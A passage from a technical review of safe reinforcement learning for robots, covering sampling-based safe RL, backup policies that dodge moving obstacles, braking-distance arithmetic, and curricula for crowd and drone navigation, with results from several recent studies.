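The prior policy can also keep learning within the limit without taking control. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a set of possible models of the environment and let the agent use only policies whose predicted cost is within the limit in every model. Their method, SBSRL, needs a calibrated initial model, and at least one policy must be safe by some margin under all admissible dynamics. That policy ensures that the agent has a safe choice in the first episode. As data rule out some of the possible dynamics, more policies qualify.

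Fallback methods such as SOOPER assess each action by what would happen if the prior policy took over next. If the prior policy handles narrow gaps badly, SOOPER may block a gap that the exploring policy could drive through safely. SBSRL avoids this weakness by assessing the new policy on its own predicted cost. However, SBSRL has no fallback, so if the models are wrong and costs mount halfway through an episode, it can adjust only before the next one. In SOOPER, the running total of costs can still trigger the fallback during the episode.

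Vignola and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, provided that the program draws enough models for one of them to be close to the truth. For example, their formula requires about 490,000 models for a system with four state variables, a bound of 2 on the prior model's error, a value of 1 for the term that measures how hard the truth is to match by chance, and a 5% chance of error. Their experiments used 30 models when the models were of the kind that the theory covers, and 5 when they were neural networks. They describe the neural-network version as a heuristic to which the theorems don't apply.

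In two simulated tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit with only a few models, while agents that respected the limit only under the average model exceeded it in the task itself. In five further simulated tasks with neural networks, SBSRL stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods that did so. The comparison included SOOPER. On the same kind of race car, SBSRL improved on its prior over 75 episodes in each of three training runs. Vignola and colleagues set the limit at 15 so that the car could brush against the tyres but not hit them hard.

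## Do these methods work when the hazards move?

Most results so far come from stationary hazards. A moving hazard can hit a robot that has stopped, so a safeguard has to predict where the hazard will be and move the robot out of its way. Backup policies that learn to evade hazards have made collisions much rarer in simulation, especially when the hazards move predictably. Curricula with growing crowds are now common, but few studies compare them with direct training. The clearest comparison measures only the final policy.

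### What motion adds to the problem

If the gravel doesn't move, the robot's position and speed are enough to predict whether it will drive onto the gravel. But a 2-metre gap from a person crossing the floor may be safe or dangerous, depending on how fast and in which direction the person is walking. The state therefore has to include each hazard's velocity, or enough recent readings to infer it. *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026) gives its policy two seconds of history for up to five moving obstacles, and *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the last five lidar scans. A policy with this history can still misjudge where a person will go, because people can change direction.

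Moving hazards can also be out of sight until just before they arrive. In *SNAP*, Wolfram, Roth and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to walk among pedestrians using a map of the 5-by-5-metre area around it. The robot is about 1.5 metres long, so the map shows only about 1.75 metres in front of it. If the robot stands still, a pedestrian walking straight at it covers that distance in 3.5 seconds at 0.5 m/s, but in about 1.3 seconds at 1.3 m/s.

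Standing still is not a safe fallback when hazards move. Wu and colleagues tested ORCA, a classical method that picks the collision-free velocity closest to the robot's preferred velocity, and gave it the exact position and velocity of every obstacle. In their most demanding arena, ORCA collided in 14% of runs and ran out of time in another 51%. In one run in a similar arena, the robot stood still in a corner for a long time, until two obstacles closed in and left it almost no safe velocity.

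### Three metres of warning

Suppose a robot is driving at 1 m/s and can brake at 0.5 m/s². It takes 2 seconds and 1 metre to stop, so a safeguard that brakes needs 1 metre of warning to avoid a patch of gravel.

Now suppose an obstacle is coming the other way at 1 m/s. It covers 2 metres while the robot is braking, so the two need a gap of at least 3 metres when braking begins. In general, a robot with speed v and braking rate a, facing an obstacle with speed u, needs a gap of

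v² / (2a) + u × v / a

If the obstacle moves at 2 m/s, the gap grows to 5 metres. Noticing the obstacle half a second late adds 1 metre in the first case and 1.5 metres in the second.

Braking in time only postpones the collision, because the obstacle keeps coming. If the robot must then move 1 metre to clear the path, and accelerates at the same 0.5 m/s², it needs another 2 seconds. The obstacle covers 2 more metres in that time, so the robot needs 5 metres of warning in total. A robot that has learned to swerve without stopping may need less.

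The same arithmetic applies to CISR's trigger states, which must cover every route into danger. Four cells around the lake were enough in the small grid, but if the lake can also move one cell per step, the gap between student and lake can shrink by two cells per step, so the triggers must include every cell within two moves of the lake. That is twelve cells plus the lake itself, or just over half of the 25-cell grid. On a real floor, where speeds vary, the trigger has to depend on the hazard's velocity as well as its distance.

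The reset rule also becomes harder to satisfy, because the lake may have moved into the student's previous cell by the time a soft reset returns the student there. Triggers can fail altogether when a hazard is hidden. If a person can step out from behind a shelf, the robot may go from an apparently safe state to a collision in one step, unless the designer treats every blind corner as a trigger. Fallback methods such as SOOPER have the same difficulty, since their prior policy must be able to evade the hazard and their model must predict how it moves.

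### A backup policy that learns to dodge

Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, trained a backup policy for exactly this purpose. Their robot is an arm with a fixed base, which must avoid moving obstacles, the table and itself. They tested it in three simulated settings:

- **Space.** A model space station and an asteroid orbit the arm on fixed paths.
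- **Ball.** Balls fly at the arm from random directions, and a new one follows as soon as the last has missed.
- **Human.** A person moves a hand to random points without taking any notice of the robot.

The backup policy learns first, and its only task is to avoid collisions. Each training episode lasts at most 2 seconds and starts with the arm and obstacles arranged randomly, often with the arm already moving fast. The policy earns more reward the further the arm stays from obstacles, and a bonus if the episode ends without a collision. Training raised the share of episodes that ended safely from 38–51% to 91–94%. The share can't reach 100% because some random starts make a collision unavoidable.

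Kiemel and colleagues then freeze the backup policy and train a second policy on the real task. The program checks each action that the task policy proposes:

1. It simulates the proposed action for one step of 0.1 seconds.
2. It continues the simulation with the backup policy in control for N more steps.
3. If nothing collides, the arm carries out the proposed action.
4. If something does, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

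The arm then always has a known escape, because its backup movement is part of a path that the program has just found to be safe. This guarantees that the arm avoids every collision if the simulation is accurate and the program finds a new safe path before the old one ends.

### How far ahead to look

Kiemel and colleagues tested the check on its own by proposing random actions for the arm. Without a backup policy, the arm collided after about 3 seconds in every setting. The table shows the average number of seconds before a collision for different look-ahead times. In the last column, the simulation used the hand's true future movement.

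| Look-ahead with the backup policy | Space | Ball | Human | Human, future known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 seconds | 6.8 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.5 seconds | 170 | 64 | 63 | 701 |
| 2 seconds | Over 2,000 | 160 | 72 | Over 2,000 |
| 3 seconds | Over 2,000 | 116 | 65 | Over 2,000 |
| Braking instead of dodging | 13.9 | 21.3 | 31.9 | – |

The last row comes from an earlier method by two members of the same group, in which the fallback stops the arm. This method reliably kept the arm from hitting the table or itself, and every remaining collision was with a moving obstacle. It overrode more of the arm's actions than the dodging policy did, yet gave less protection.

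The two columns for the human setting separate the effect of movement from the effect of unpredictability. When the program was given the hand's future path, a look-ahead of 2 seconds almost eliminated collisions. When it had to predict the path, the arm collided about once every 72 seconds, and looking further ahead didn't help because a single simulated future becomes less informative the further it extends.

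In the ball setting, the arm also has no safe place to go, because balls come from all sides. On its own, the backup policy avoided collisions there for 85 seconds on average, compared with more than 40,000 seconds in the other two settings, where it can steer the arm out of the obstacles' reach.

### Estimating the risk from experience

Simulating every action was too slow for real use, because with a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds or more, the calculation took longer than the movement it was checking. Kiemel and colleagues therefore also trained a *risk network*, which predicts the simulation's result as a collision probability. To collect training data, they started the simulator in random states, took one random action, let the backup policy act for 2 seconds and recorded whether anything collided. The network runs in less than a fifth of the available time, and its predictions can reflect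 uncertainty about where the hand will go, but its errors are a new source of risk.

If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the backup policy takes over for that step. The risk network worked best when applied to the next state, which requires a forecast of where the obstacles will be. When applied only to the current state, it tended to trigger the backup policy too late.

With this protection, the arm learned to reach for random target points. In the space setting it reached about one target per second and collided once every 7 to 27 minutes, depending on the threshold and the type of risk network. It collided every 69 to 89 seconds in the setting with thrown balls, and every 96 to 191 seconds next to the human. That last rate is 19 to 38 collisions per hour, too many for a real arm working beside a person. A lower threshold reduced collisions, but the arm also reached fewer targets.

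In a second task, the arm shot balls into moving basketball hoops, using the same backup policies and risk networks without retraining. The trained arm scored more than one hoop per second in each setting. It went more than 20,000 seconds between collisions in the space and human settings, but 86 seconds in the thrown-ball setting. Kiemel and colleagues don't explain why the human setting was so much safer here than in the reaching task. It was probably because the arm could throw from outside the hand's reach but couldn't avoid the hand's reach when it had to touch random points.

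The method also worked on a real arm, but only in the space setting, with the station and the asteroid assumed to move exactly as in training. This test shows that the networks are fast enough and the movements smooth enough for real joints. It doesn't show how the arm would handle a hazard that moves unpredictably. All the results also assume that the robot knows where the obstacles are. The figures above leave out the simulated collisions from which the backup policy and the risk network learned.

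### An agent that cannot stop

In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards*, Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that cannot stand still. It crosses a field 100 units long and 50 wide at a constant one unit per step, and can only steer. The field contains rotating sprinklers, each of which sweeps a wedge-shaped area that the agent must not enter. In some tests every sprinkler turned at a constant 10 degrees per second, while in others each sprinkler's speed drifted randomly between 5 and 15 degrees per second.

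The learned policy, trained with PPO, went through two curricula:

- **Episode termination.** At first, leaving the field didn't end the episode. Later in training it did.
- **Number of hazards.** The field began with no sprinklers and ended with between 9 and 12.

According to Iceland and colleagues, the change in termination prevents degenerate policies. An untrained agent that can't stop soon wanders off the field, and if that ended every episode, the agent would see little of the route to the goal. The idea resembles CISR's switch from soft to hard resets. The agent also trained with constant sprinklers and a full view of the field before moving to the harder versions. Iceland and colleagues didn't train an agent without these stages, so their results don't show what any of the stages contributed.

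It did compare the learned policy with classical planners, which search through possible routes. Each ran on the same 1,000 fields per condition:

| Sprinklers | Agent's view | Learned policy | Best classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Whole field | 85.3% | 100%, after 39 seconds of planning on average |
| Constant | 20 units | 81.3% | 96.4%, with pauses of several seconds to replan |
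| Random | Whole field | 76.3% | 75.6%, with 1 second per decision |
| Random | 20 units | 75.9% | 74.8%, with 1 second per decision |

A planner is clearly safer if the designer knows how the hazards will move and there is time to calculate. With random sprinklers, the planner matched the learned policy only when it had one second per decision. With 0.01 seconds, it succeeded in 14% of runs. The learned policy took less than 0.003 seconds per decision and found shorter routes, about 150 steps compared with nearly 200 for the planner.

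Iceland and colleagues conclude that unpredictable movement matters more than a limited view. Random speeds lowered the learned policy's success by 9 percentage points when the agent could see the whole field, while limiting the view lowered it by at most 4 points. This conclusion may not extend to crowds, because a sprinkler's centre never moves and a view of 20 units gives the agent about 20 steps of warning, far more than Wolfram and colleagues' robot had of a fast pedestrian. Every test also used the same kind of field as the training, yet the learned policy still failed about one time in four when speeds were random.

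### Curricula that researchers compared with direct training

The most informative comparison for moving hazards comes from Xu and colleagues' *NavRL++*. They trained a simulated drone in an area of 40 by 40 metres. The obstacles moved at up to 1.5 m/s and changed direction at random, at least every 2 seconds. The curriculum varied how many there were:

| Stage | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
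|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 60 |
| 2 | 350 | 80 |
| 3 | 400 | 100 |
| 4 | 400 | 120 |
| 5 | 400 | 140 |

Training had two phases. In the first, the drone had perfect information. In the second, which fine-tuned the same policy, it had to cope with noisy sensors, delays and obstacles it sometimes failed to detect. The curriculum raised the overall success rate by just over 1% in the first phase and about 10% in the second, compared with training without one. Among moving obstacles, the gain in the second phase was more than 15%.

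The benefit was therefore largest when the drone's information was poor, which is when a real-world robot most needs help. But harder stages didn't always help. Stage 5 slightly lowered success in the first phase, and stages 4 and 5 did the same in the second, so Xu and colleagues left them out of the final schedule. The comparison measures only the trained policy's success, so it doesn't show whether the drone crashed less while learning.

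Two other drone studies tested their training stages. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), a drone that trained in a single step rather than in stages failed on all three race tracks. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines an initialisation with a curriculum. The drone first learns from example routes computed with information it won't have in flight, then practises on increasingly difficult courses. The examples sped up early learning, and the curriculum mattered more in complex surroundings. Both studies concern flight through random clutter, and neither isolates the effect of hazard movement.

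### Curricula that researchers only used

Most recent work on crowds includes a curriculum without testing what it adds. Wolfram and colleagues gradually increase the number of pedestrians, because training collapsed when it started with dense crowds. *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* (2026) raises the maximum density from 0.05 to 0.2 people per square metre. In *Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2025), the robot meets one pedestrian in the first phase and five in the last. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) compares three algorithms trained on the same curriculum, so the comparison can't isolate the curriculum's effect. The drone in *E2E-Fly* (2026) trains first in empty space, then among sparse obstacles and finally at high speed.

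Wu and colleagues vary the most. Their curriculum has ten levels, and each level changes four things:

- **Number.** The arena fills up gradually, to a maximum of eight moving obstacles.
- **Speed.** The top speed rises from a tenth of its maximum towards the full value.
- **Predictability.** Obstacles at the lowest level move in straight lines. At the highest, each has a 45% chance at regular intervals of changing speed or stopping.
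- **Terrain.** Bumps grow from nothing to 7 centimetres.

The robot moves up a level when it finishes within half a metre of the goal, and down a level when it finishes more than 2 metres away. A robot that advances too early can go back, unlike an agent on Toonen and Simão's adaptive curriculum. But all four difficulties rise together, so we can't tell from this design which of them needs a gradual start.

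Several of these simulators also let the pedestrians ignore the robot. *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation* does this to keep the robot from relying on people to get out of its way. Wu and colleagues also give practical reasons. Obstacles that avoid each other are slow to simulate, tend to form jams that block the robot, and produce fewer of the fast encounters from which it learns most.

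### Faster hazards and unfamiliar movement

Wu and colleagues then tested their robot among obstacles that did avoid each other, some of which also avoided the robot. It succeeded in 81% to 94% of runs in four new arenas, compared with 78% in the training arena. The robot therefore coped with the new movement pattern, but that pattern was also easier than the one in training. The results support training robots in crowds that are harder to navigate than real ones. They don't show how the robot would handle people who move more erratically than its training obstacles did.

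Pedestrians' speed seems to matter more than their number. Wolfram and colleagues varied the two separately in a 30-by-30-metre area. The robot succeeded in 82% of runs with 10 pedestrians and 73% with 16. But with 13 pedestrians, success fell from 84% when they walked at 0.5 m/s to 65% at 0.9 m/s and 45% at 1.3 m/s, which is an ordinary walking pace. Wolfram and colleagues blame the robot's small map, which leaves it little time to react. If they are right, a curriculum over speed can't solve the problem without a longer-range sensor.

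However, Wilson's (2026) master's thesis, *Analysis and Improvement of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, found that a simulated robot trained in stages could avoid obstacles that moved faster or differently than in training. The stages had more obstacles, higher speeds and larger arenas, and to advance, the robot had to succeed in at least 75% of test runs and collide in at most 15%. After training with obstacles at up to 1.2 m/s, it succeeded in 98% of runs at 3 m/s. It also succeeded in 97% of runs when the obstacles moved in circles, a pattern it had not seen in training.

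The difference is probably due to how often the robots met obstacles. Wilson's arena had four moving obstacles in 2,500 square metres, or one per 625 square metres, while Wolfram and colleagues had one per 69. When Wilson put the same obstacles into a 10-by-10-metre arena, success fell to 18%. Wilson attributes this to the robot starting close to the walls, but the obstacles were also 25 times as dense. Success fell in much larger arenas too, so crowding isn't the whole explanation. A high success rate at an unfamiliar speed is weak evidence of safety if the robot rarely has to avoid anything.

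Wilson also tried to adapt the trained robot to harder conditions with a further 10,000 training steps. The extra training lowered its success rate from 99% to 95% with faster obstacles, and from 97.5% to 86.5% when the obstacles were both faster and more numerous. It was long enough to disrupt the robot's learned behaviour but too short to improve it. A brief warm start on the real task can therefore make an agent less safe, even when the goal stays the same.

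Another approach is to teach the agent how far to trust its predictions. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025), the agent observes a running estimate of the error in its forecasts of where people will walk, and learns under a constraint that accounts for this error. When pedestrians change speed, follow different rules or start walking in groups, the forecasts get worse, the estimate rises and the agent can become more careful. The agent was trained without a curriculum and was much more robust to all three changes than earlier methods.

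### From fixed hazards to moving ones

Skills learned among fixed hazards can carry over to moving ones. Knight and Achiam's robots practised only among walls but stayed within their cost limit among moving people. Results from faster machines are less encouraging.

*ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) trained drones only on fixed obstacles, then tested them with obstacles crossing their path. A standard policy succeeded in 83% of flights when the obstacles moved at 1 m/s and 38% at 5 m/s. A second policy, which had also learned to slow down near obstacles, fell from 96% to 33%. With only 24 flights at each speed, the success rates in between fluctuate, but both policies failed most flights at 5 m/s.

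The second policy's habit of slowing down near walls gives the drone more time to turn. Among the fixed obstacles where it was learned, the habit cut collisions from 8.4% to 2.6%, with both policies commanded to fly at the same speeds. But Azad and colleagues note that when something approaches at 5 m/s, the safe response may be to accelerate away. A curriculum that begins with fixed hazards and adds movement later could teach the same habit, which the agent would then have to partly unlearn.

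*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another drone trained only among fixed obstacles. It succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights among dense moving ones, and most failures involved obstacles approaching from its blind spots. It also completed all ten real flights past an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s. However, the obstacle was slow, and a drone that fails about one flight in four could still complete ten in a row.

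Wolfram and colleagues compared their robot's policy with ViPlanner, a route planner trained in static scenes. Adding 16 pedestrians lowered ViPlanner's success from 80% to 58%. Their own policy, trained among pedestrians and limited to a similarly narrow view, fell from 89% to 76%. The smaller drop suggests that training with movement helps, although the two systems differ in other ways. Letting the robot see in all directions raised success by 6 percentage points with pedestrians and 7 without. Wolfram and colleagues conclude that a robot among moving obstacles needs this full view, but in this test it was no more valuable when things moved.

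Risk estimates may carry over less well than driving skills. ABS, an existing method for fast four-legged robots, switches to a recovery policy when a learned network predicts a collision. Wu and colleagues tried to retrain that network among moving obstacles, but the training didn't converge, so they kept the original network and recovery policy and retrained only the policy that normally controls the robot. In their most crowded test, ABS collided in 44% of runs, compared with 16% for their method. With ABS, the robot braked in several emergencies but kept walking into crowded areas. Kiemel and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate backup policy and risk network for each kind of movement, which is practical only if the designer knows in advance how the hazards will move.
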